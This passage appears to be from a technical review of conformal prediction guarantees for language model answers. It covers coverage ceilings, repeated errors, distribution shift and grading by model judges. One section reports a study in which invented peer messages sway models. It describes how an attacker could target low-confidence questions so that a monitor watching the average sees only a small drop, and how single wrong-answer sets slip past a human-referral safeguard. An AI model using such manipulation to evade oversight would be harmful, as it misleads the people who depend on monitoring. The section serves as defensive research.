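| Dates | 70% | 25% | 39% |
| Dates | 90% | 72% | 36% |
| Shapes | 70% | 20% | 38% |
| Shapes | 90% | 76% | 42% |

On shapes, then, a system with a 90% target would show the label three times out of four. When it didn't, its list of names would lack the right one about 42% of the time. CPQ's advantage also disappears on these tasks at the 90% target. Conformal Language Modeling used the label in 77% of sets for shapes and 63% for dates, although its coverage on dates was only 84%.

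### A mistake the model repeats

If all ten samples name Davy, no answer occurs exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. That estimate may be accurate, because the model may never give another answer. But the missing mass covers only unsampled answers that the model might give, and the correct answer may not be among them.

If the model gave each answer as often as that answer was correct, the missing mass would equal the chance that the right answer was never sampled. Noorani and colleagues assume the model does this when they derive the scores and the stopping rule. Their coverage theorem holds without the assumption, but the usefulness of the label depends on it.

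Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, gives an example in which the samples disagree. When asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp in 36 of 50 samples and Madrid in the other 14. The museum is in Amsterdam. The Good–Turing estimate is again zero because no answer appeared exactly once.

Repeated mistakes are common enough to matter. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples for each question a model had got wrong and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. Every such error has an estimated missing mass of zero. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but their self-consistent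 errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent.

Semantic entropy also misses self-consistent errors, which a model repeats across samples. In those tests, it separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers trained on a model's activations did better, and they improved further when Tan and colleagues added the activations of a second model reading the same answer. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error.

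The right answer can also be missing from the samples even when the model can recognise it. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model did not produce the right answer in 1,000 attempts but ranked it above every wrong candidate when shown it. More sampling would not help much in these cases, but showing the model candidates from another source might.

The Good–Turing estimate is better justified when the samples come from the same source as the truth. CPQ counts the model's own answers, which are evidence about the model. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) adds a similar catch-all label, a "joker", to classification tasks in which new categories can appear. It counts the true categories of past cases, so a category that occurs once is evidence about what the next true category might be.

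### The coverage ceiling

Without a catch-all label, coverage is still capped at the share of questions whose samples include a right answer. This share is the coverage ceiling, which Azizi calls matchability. It equals 1 minus the failure rate that Li and colleagues estimate with their minimum achievable risk.

Azizi's method, CAELUM, asks the model for five rewordings of a question, draws ten answers to each and groups the 50 answers by meaning. It then builds a conformal prediction set from the groups, allowing larger sets where the answers vary more. The target was 90% coverage. These are the results for three small open-weight models on SimpleQA, whose makers chose questions that were hard for GPT-4:

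| Model | Coverage ceiling | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The two columns are identical because the program kept every group that contained a correct answer. Each figure comes from only 150 test questions. Over all 500 SimpleQA questions in the study, Ministral's ceiling was 0.426. On TriviaQA, coverage ranged from 0.678 to 0.811, again equal to the ceiling. A set of synthetic instructions was the only dataset on which any model reached 90%.

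CAELUM's adjustment for varying answers made almost no difference. Its sets averaged about 2.21 answers, the same as with a simpler version. When the target is above the ceiling, the program has to keep nearly everything, so a better score makes little difference.

Sampling more answers per question increased the share of questions with at least one right answer, but the gains shrank. Azizi found that going from 5 answers to 50 raised this share by 3 to 14 percentage points in the 26 combinations of model and dataset where it started below 90%. Going from 5 to 10 answers added 2.2 points on average, while going from 40 to 45 and from 45 to 50 added only 0.3 each.

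A larger model also helped modestly. With 50 answers per question, the ceiling over all 2,104 questions was 61.1% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. The larger model raised the ceiling by 13.5 points on one set of ambiguous questions but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA. Azizi also tried passing doubtful questions to a larger model. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, Qwen3-32B rescued at most 1.3% of the questions on which the system would otherwise have abstained.

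### Predicting which questions are answerable

If the ceiling cannot be raised, a developer can try to predict which questions sampling will answer correctly. Azizi trains a classifier to do this from the question alone, using inputs including its meaning, length and first word. Azizi then calibrates the prediction sets only on questions that the classifier marks as answerable.

The theorem limits coverage among such questions. Let ρ be the share of them for which sampling fails after all. Then

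1 − α − ρ ≤ coverage among questions predicted answerable ≤ 1 − ρ

The upper limit holds because no set of samples can cover a question on which sampling fails. For the lower limit, a new question's score is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, by the conformal argument. Sampling may fail on some of the questions that pass, and these are misses whatever their score, but questions on which sampling fails make up at most a share ρ of all questions.

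The theorem assumes that the developer trains the classifier on separate questions and that the calibration questions and new questions are exchangeable. It holds for any classifier, however bad, because ρ accounts for the classifier's mistakes. Azizi measured ρ in a separate test at three cutoffs for the classifier's predicted probability. The last column shows the result of applying the theorem to the averages.

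| Cutoff | Questions selected | Sampling failures among them (ρ) | Coverage range at a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 32.9% | 57.1–67.1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 26.5% | 63.5–73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 16.1% | 73.9–83.9% |

Even the strictest cutoff, which sets aside four questions in five, leaves 90% out of reach on average.

The full penalty is often avoidable. It can apply because CAELUM divides each score by a measure of how much the answers vary, so a failed question can score better than an answered one. If failures always had the worst score, as they do in effect in Li and colleagues' method, coverage would be about the smaller of 1 − α and 1 − ρ. With ρ at 5%, coverage would be about 90%, whereas the theorem guarantees only 85%.

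In the main test of this approach, coverage averaged 0.74 among questions predicted answerable and 0.65 among all questions. Coverage is higher in the first group because the classifier selects questions whose sets are more likely to contain a right answer, without adding answers to any set. Suppose it selects 580 of 1,000 questions. If coverage is 74% among those and 65% overall, the sets cover 429 of the 580 and 221 of the remaining 420, or 53%. Knowing which group a question belongs to helps a user judge how likely its set is to contain a right answer.

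The average of 0.74 also excludes the 42 evaluations, out of 120, in which the classifier was close to guessing or had only one kind of outcome to learn from. Azizi used the calibration labels to decide which evaluations to exclude, so the theorem does not strictly cover those that remain.

### Two ways to decide when to add the label

Azizi trained a second classifier that runs after sampling, so it can use more information than the question alone. Its 15 inputs include the shares of the two most common answers, the number of different answers, several measures of entropy and how often the model declined to answer. The program adds a catch-all label when the predicted risk of failure passes a calibrated threshold. Azizi compared it with the Good–Turing estimate and with the part of CPQ that calibrates the sets, on 29 combinations of model and dataset with a 90% target.

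| Method | AUROC for detecting failures | Sets with the label | Labelled sets that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing with a calibrated threshold | 0.550 | 87.8% | 37.1% |
| CPQ's calibration module | – | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| CAELUM's detector | 0.780 | 45.9% | 56.9% |

A labelled set "needed" the label if no sample was right. This was true of roughly a third of all questions, so labels placed at random would have been right about a third of the time, and CPQ's were only slightly more accurate. Ordinary coverage was 65%, so a perfect detector could have reached 90% by labelling about a quarter of the sets. CAELUM's detector labelled nearly twice as many.

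The detector also had the advantage of training on labelled failures, often from other models answering the same questions, whereas the Good–Turing estimate needs no training. Its AUROC fell only to 0.751 when the training data excluded every model from the tested model's family, but the data still included other families' answers to the same questions. Azizi found that two models agreed about 81% of the time on whether a question was answerable, so one model's failure is a strong hint that another will fail. The detector's performance on new questions is unknown.

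### Why the label was rare in one study and common in the other

Most of the difference between the 84.8% in Azizi's comparison and the 16% that Noorani and colleagues report comes from how far the target lay above the ceiling. On school mathematics, CPQ met a 90% target with no labels, so the samples fell only slightly short of 95%. The model failed far more often on dates and shapes, where CPQ's label rates at the 90% target were 72% and 76% respectively.

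The results on shapes also suggest that the label was a poor predictor of misses there. As the target rose from 60% to 90%, the share of labelled sets rose from 7% to 76%, but the miss rate among unlabelled sets stayed near 40%, as it would if sets were labelled at random. The comparison is rough because the number of samples also changed with the target, but it is consistent with an AUROC close to 0.5.

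Repeated mistakes explain how the label can end up on every set, as it did in 24 of Azizi's 29 combinations. A failed calibration question with an estimated missing mass of zero gets a score of 2, the worst possible. With 1,000 calibration questions and a 90% target, 100 such questions are enough to raise the threshold to 2, and then every new question gets the label, regardless of its samples. Azizi's figures for the Good–Turing estimate support this explanation, since catching 90% of the failures required flagging all the other questions too.

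The set-up probably made such ties more common. Azizi drew a fixed 50 answers per question at a temperature of 0.5, and with that many fairly similar samples, a wrong answer will rarely occur just once. Azizi did not use CPQ's stopping rule, which would have varied the number of samples by question. The 50 answers also came from five rewordings of each question, while the Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from a single distribution. The type of question may also matter, because slips in arithmetic tend to produce a different wrong number each time, which raises the estimate, while a false belief about a museum's location produces the same city repeatedly.

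### Stronger models and longer answers

Azizi's main tests used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Noorani and colleagues used two models from 2023 and 2024, so the ceilings are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. On AA-Omniscience, sets that included Claude Fable 5.2's first answer would have at least 79% coverage. To reach 90%, further samples would have to supply the right answer to about half of the remaining questions, and neither study shows whether they would.

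A higher ceiling would not necessarily make the Good–Turing estimate more useful. If the trend that Tan and colleagues found in models of up to 72 billion parameters continues, stronger models will make fewer errors, but a larger share will be self-consistent. The estimate would then be zero for most of the errors it is meant to detect.

Both studies tested only questions with short answers. Page-long accounts of the discovery of fluorine, for example, would almost never have exactly the same content, so every sample would occur once and the estimated missing mass would be 1 for every question, easy or hard. A program could count individual claims instead, but it would then estimate how many claims the model has yet to make, and a page can be right without containing all of them. Azizi also did not test conversations or tasks carried out by AI agents.

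## Changed questions and imperfect grading, 2019–2026

In most experiments with these methods, researchers shuffle the questions of one benchmark, calibrate on some and measure errors on the rest. They repeat this with new shuffles, often hundreds of times, and average the results. Shuffling makes the calibration and test questions exchangeable, so the main assumption of the theorems holds in the experiment even if it would fail in practice.

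### What a random split can test

Some of these tests cannot fail. One is the comparison by Hu and colleagues of MiRD's average bound on sampling failures with the average failure rate on the test questions. Let r be the share of all the benchmark's questions on which sampling fails. Averaged over every possible split, the failure rate on the test questions is exactly r, and the bound with N calibration questions is

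(N × r + 1) / (N + 1) = r + (1 − r) / (N + 1)

This is at least r for any model, any questions and any admission rule, so no data could have contradicted the bound. The close match that Hu and colleagues report shows that their program works and that the bound is tight.

Random splits can also expose a false theorem or a bad extra assumption, but even 500 splits of the same questions cannot show what happens when users ask questions unlike those in the benchmark.

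Leaving the questions in their original order makes the test harder. Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset and tested on the last 40%. One dataset listed news articles by date, and another listed trivia questions by source document. With a fixed abstention threshold, the error rate exceeded its target in 15 of 25 cases, even though the calibration and test questions came from the same datasets.

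### No useful guarantee for every question

A marginal guarantee can hold even when results are very poor for some questions, and even if the questions are exchangeable. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients on average but never for patients under 25. A guarantee for every patient, or every question, would rule this out, but Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, had proved that no distribution-free method can give one without returning uselessly large sets. Barber and colleagues extended the result to weaker guarantees.

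The reason is that calibration data provide almost no information about any one question. Suppose exact questions hardly ever repeat, so the calibration set almost certainly doesn't include the question of who first isolated fluorine. Suppose also that there are 1,000 possible worlds, identical except that a different person first isolated fluorine in each. The calibration data are the same in all of them, so a method cannot use the data to adapt its answer set to the world it is in. To cover the right name at least 90% of the time in every world, it has to include each of the 1,000 names at least 90% of the time, so its sets must contain at least 900 names on average.

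Most of these worlds are implausible, but a distribution-free method can't exclude them on that basis. The argument doesn't apply to a question that users ask repeatedly, because the calibration set can contain it many times. A developer can also get a stronger guarantee by accepting extra assumptions. Zhang and Candès (2024), cited in *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), obtained an approximate guarantee for individual cases by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions.

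A more modest aim is 90% coverage in every group, however defined, that makes up at least 5% of questions. A method with 99.5% overall coverage achieves this, because even if all its misses (0.5% of questions) fell into one group of 5%, that group would still have 90% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can do substantially better. However, 99.5% is usually far above the highest coverage that sets of sampled answers can reach.

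### Separate thresholds for chosen groups

A developer can do better by naming a few groups in advance. Suppose a system meets its 90% target on 1,000 questions like this:

| Topics | Questions | Sets without a right answer | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 800 | 16 | 98% |
| Rarest fifth | 200 | 84 | 58% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

The overall figure doesn't show this gap, and it depends on the mix of questions. If half of users' questions were about rare topics, overall coverage would fall to 78%, even with the same model and threshold.

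The remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. The usual proof then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% for both common and rare topics. Sets become smaller for common topics and larger for rare ones. Overall coverage also stays at least 90% for any mix of the two groups, as long as the questions within each group don't change.

The groups must be recognisable from the question, because the program has to pick a threshold before anyone knows the answer. Each group also needs enough calibration questions. With 200 questions, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration sets is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000. Groups may overlap, as in the threshold formula of Cherian and colleagues, but Barber and colleagues show that prediction sets have to grow as the collection of groups becomes more complex.

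Setting a separate threshold for a group of questions cannot add answers that the model never gave. On PopQA, Azizi calibrated only on questions that a classifier had marked as answerable, and coverage in that group still failed an informal check in 19 of 20 runs.

### Giving old questions new weights

If a developer knows how the mix of questions has changed, the old calibration set may still be usable. Suppose rare topics rise from 20% of questions to 50%. Each calibration question on a rare topic then gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each one on a common topic gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Taking the threshold from the weighted scores restores the guarantee, as long as the relation between questions and right answers has not changed.

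For real prompts, the shares aren't known. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate the weights from a batch of new prompts without using their answers. They turn every prompt into an embedding and train a classifier to tell the new prompts from the calibration prompts. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives a calibration prompt a 75% chance of being new, the odds are 3 to 1, so the prompt gets a weight of 3.

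The standard weighting method also gives the new question a weight and counts it as a possible miss. If 1,000 calibration questions have an average weight of 1 and the target miss rate is 10%, the program must return every possible answer when the new question's weight exceeds 111. Lin and colleagues avoid this by replacing that weight with the largest one in the calibration set. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, they report more reliable coverage than with equal weights, especially when the subjects differ greatly.

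The weights are still estimates. Lin and colleagues point out that a related method with fixed weights can fall short of its target coverage by an amount that depends on how much the new data differ from the old. Nobody can measure that difference without the right answers to the new questions.

### The same questions with different settings

The scores can change even when the questions stay the same, because companies often adjust a model's temperature or use quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a 90% target. They set the threshold under each of 12 combinations of precision and temperature, then ran the models with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5.

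With matching settings, average coverage was 90.2%. With the other 11 combinations, it averaged 63.9%, and with the worst of them it was 50.8%.

Much of this is explained by how temperature changes the probabilities. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and the third is correct. A threshold of 5% keeps the correct option. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%, so the same threshold removes it.

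Some changes barely affected coverage, and some raised it above the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every setting the company might use and adopting the loosest resulting threshold. The guarantee then holds for each of those settings, but the sets are larger. They did not test free-text answers, where temperature also changes which answers the program samples.

### A threshold moved to another dataset

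Kotte also calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another. Twelve of the 16 transfers involved finding names in text, and only four involved question answering, from TriviaQA to Natural Questions. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answers given, and a fixed threshold missed it on 14 of the 16.

The other rule in the test was adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It adjusts the threshold after every question according to whether the system has just made an error. Kotte tried seven step sizes for the adjustment, from 0.001 to 0.1, and each one also missed the target on 14 transfers. These are the question-answering results, with a step size of 0.01 for the adaptive rule:

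| Model | Errors if it answered everything | Errors among answers, fixed threshold | Errors among answers, adaptive rule | Declined, adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 56% | 77% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 52% | 79% | 17% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 39% | 34% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 44% | 73% | 8% |

The fixed threshold failed because a score that indicated a reliable answer to a trivia question did not indicate one for a search query. The new tasks were also very hard for these models, with error rates without abstention between 40% and 84% across all 16 transfers. Even with a score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the system would have had to decline at least a third of the inputs in the easiest transfer and 82% in the hardest. Under both rules, the system answered almost nothing in the two transfers that met the target.

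The adaptive rule seems to have failed partly because of a mistake in its design. In Kotte's formula,

new threshold = old threshold + step size × (α − loss)

where the loss for question answering is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 after a right answer or an abstention. The system answers when its score is at or above the threshold. A wrong answer therefore lowers the threshold, and the system answers more. If errors exceed 10% of questions, the threshold keeps falling until the system answers nearly everything. If they stay below 10%, it rises until the system answers nearly nothing. The results fit this pattern, since the adaptive system declined at most 10% of inputs on eight transfers and more than 90% on four. The same drift towards silence could explain why the rule did well when Kotte kept datasets in their original order, missing the target in only one of 25 cases.

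Reversing the sign would not have been enough, because the rule limits wrong answers per question asked, not the error rate among answers given.

### What the monitor needs to know

Kotte's alternative is a monitor that grades the system's answer to every question as it arrives, including questions the system declines. For each possible threshold, the monitor tracks the error rate among all the answers that would have passed and adds a margin large enough to remain valid however often one checks it. The system answers only at thresholds where this rate plus the margin is at most 10%.

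On the 16 transfers, the monitor never exceeded the target, but it also certified nothing, and a system that withholds every answer would get the same result. The monitor was more useful on easier tasks, letting through 65–97% of outputs in data extraction at a 10% target and in finding names in news text at a 40% target.

Getting the feedback takes the most work. A person or a reliable automatic check has to grade even the answers that users never see. A program can grade computer code by running tests, but an answer about the history of chemistry needs a person with a reference work, and if that person could supply the right answer quickly, users would have little need for the model.

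Kotte argues that this feedback is essential, and proves that any rule that learns only from the answers it gives can fail under an arbitrary change in the questions. In the proof, an adversary makes the system's first answer wrong. Full feedback lets a monitor learn without exposing users to errors, but the adversary can make the monitor's first answer wrong too, because the monitor must also decide before it sees the grade. The monitor's theorem limits the average error over every question that passed the threshold, including those it only watched. After 1,000 correct answers, an abrupt change could therefore let through dozens of wrong ones before the average rose enough to stop the system.

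### Wrong answers from other models

In some systems, several models read one another's answers before replying. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested how this affects a coverage guarantee. They gave multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks to four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone, and Hu and Su used the resulting answer probabilities to set a threshold for 90% coverage. The models then received the same questions with an invented conversation in which six messages from "peers" all gave the same answer.

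When the peers agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. It rose slightly above 90% when they agreed on the right answer or disagreed with one another. With a separate threshold for each model, coverage stayed at 90% for Gemma-2-9B but dropped to 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

An attacker could do more harm by choosing which questions to target. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system by averaging their probabilities, then applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system was least confident. An attacker can identify these questions without knowing the right answers. Coverage on them fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, a drop that a company monitoring the average might attribute to chance.

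Peer pressure can also remove the warning that a large prediction set would give. Under one proposed safeguard, the system acts on an answer only if the set contains no others, and otherwise asks a person. Hu and Su found that on 12% of the questions where peer pressure had switched the system's top choice from right to wrong, the set contained only a wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it. The figure was 71% for Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested.

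Weighting the calibration questions does not help here, because the questions have not changed, so every weight is 1. Calibrating on answers given under pressure restored 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. The system could act without a person on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6% with no peers and the original threshold. The developer would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

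Hu and Su recommend measuring how often a model abandons its answer under pressure before choosing it for such a system. Models that switched more often tended to lose more coverage, even when the two measurements came from different tasks. The experiments do not cover free text, but Hu and Su note that retrieved documents and users' suggestions could influence a model in the same way.

### The same answers under different grading rules

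A guarantee also depends on the admission rule. Hu and colleagues applied several rules to LLaMA-3.1-8B's answers on TriviaQA, with five samples per question. An answer passed if its sentence similarity to the reference reached a threshold.

| Similarity required | Questions with no admissible sample | MiRD's average bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.55 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.60 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
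| 0.65 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 0.70 | 13.5% | 13.6% |

Raising the requirement from 0.5 to 0.7 multiplied the failure rate by more than 12. The failure rate was even higher under the entailment test, at 17.8%. The bound followed the measured rate each time, as it must in a random-split test, so its accuracy is no evidence that any of these rules is right. A developer who wanted a failure rate of at most 5% could get it by choosing 0.6 instead of 0.65. SAFER's main tests used 0.6 and COIN's used 0.7, which makes their error rates hard to compare.

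Azizi warns that a different matching rule may change the measured coverage ceiling too. In that study, a language model rechecked answers that the first rule had rejected, but not all of those it had accepted. This kind of check can find right answers that the rule rejected, but it leaves many wrong answers that the rule accepted.

### When a judge passes wrong answers

Many developers let a language model do the grading. Let e be the true error rate among answers given, f the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and g the share of right answers that it rejects. The error rate according to the judge is then

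m = e × (1 − f) + (1 − e) × g

Suppose 125 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge marks a fifth of those as correct but never rejects a right answer. It counts 100 errors, so the measured error rate is 10% when the true rate is 12.5%. If it accepted half of the wrong answers, a measured rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 20%.

More calibration data would not correct this. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for sampling error in the reported rate, so with more data it moves closer to m, not to e. Rejecting right answers raises the reported rate, which may partly cancel the effect of accepting wrong ones, though a developer cannot count on this. If the judge also rejected 2% of right answers, a reported 10% would mean a true rate of about 10.3%.

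The judge's mistakes may also be most common where they do the most harm. A believable wrong answer can both receive a high confidence score and pass the judge, particularly if the judge has learned the same falsehood. So f could be higher among the answers a selective system gives than among all answers.

Small grading errors accumulate with prediction sets because a question counts as a success if the judge passes any one of the samples. Suppose all the samples are wrong, and the judge passes each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It then passes at least one sample 23% of the time with five samples, and 64% of the time with 20. Drawing more samples would therefore appear to raise the coverage ceiling even if the model never produced a right answer.

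### Checking the judge

If the judge's two rates of mistake are known, solving the equation for e gives the true error rate:

e = (m − g) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. But f and g must be estimated from human-graded answers, and any uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the guarantee.

A human audit of the answers that the judge passed can bound the true error rate even when f and g are unknown. Suppose a selective system gave 500 calibration answers and the judge rejected 38. The upper bound on the judged error rate is then 9.8%. An expert checks 100 of the passed answers, chosen at random, and finds two wrong, which gives an upper bound of 6.2% on the error rate among passed answers. Every wrong answer was either rejected or passed, so the true error rate is at most 9.8 + 6.2, or 16%. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too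 low, so the combined limit holds with at least 90% probability.

The audit found only two mistakes, but it raised the guaranteed error limit from 10% to 16%. To keep the increase to at most one percentage point, the expert would have to check 299 passed answers without finding an error. For a calibration set of this size, it may be simpler to have people grade every answer.

Another option is to use a stricter judge. Quach and colleagues showed that the guarantee stays valid if the judge errs only by rejecting right answers. The stricter judge leads to larger answer sets or more abstentions.

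Judges can also abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that decides whether an answer is right without a reference answer. It first relies on the model's stored knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the answer for a person. The method uses a calibration set to choose how much uncertainty to allow at each step, with a Clopper–Pearson bound on the error rate among the verdicts given. With a 14-billion-parameter judge and a 20% target error rate, about 45% of the TriviaQA answers needed no search.

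The theorem covers one pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method tries many pairs and keeps the one that gives the most verdicts. Badshah and colleagues also report a conservative version that fixes this mismatch with a Bonferroni correction.

Calibrating a judge requires knowing which answers are right. Badshah and colleagues determined this by exact matching, word overlap or another language model. Their guarantee therefore limits disagreement with a second automatic grader, which makes errors of its own. Their method refers the judge's doubtful cases to human reviewers, but they did not carry out that review.

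Someone has to grade the cases where the judge abstains before the judge can help calibrate another system. Dropping them would bias the calibration set towards questions that are easy to judge, much as ConU's was biased towards questions with at least one correct sampled answer. Counting them all as wrong would be safe, but if the judge abstains often, few systems could meet a strict target.

### Evidence from deployed systems

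None of the studies discussed so far measured whether a guarantee held for the users of a deployed system. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as an end-to-end deployment pipeline but tests it on four question-answering benchmarks. It grades answers with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are, so a fluent wrong answer could score well. Kotte's transfer from trivia to questions that people had typed into Google is the closest to a field test, and at least a third of the answers given there were wrong under either rule.

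A company could gather better evidence with existing statistical methods by having experts grade a random sample of 500 answers its system gave in a month. If they found at most 38 wrong, the Clopper–Pearson bound would put that month's error rate below 10% with 95% confidence, regardless of how the calibration questions differed from the real ones. The result would not cover the following month, when users might ask about other things or the company might have changed the model.
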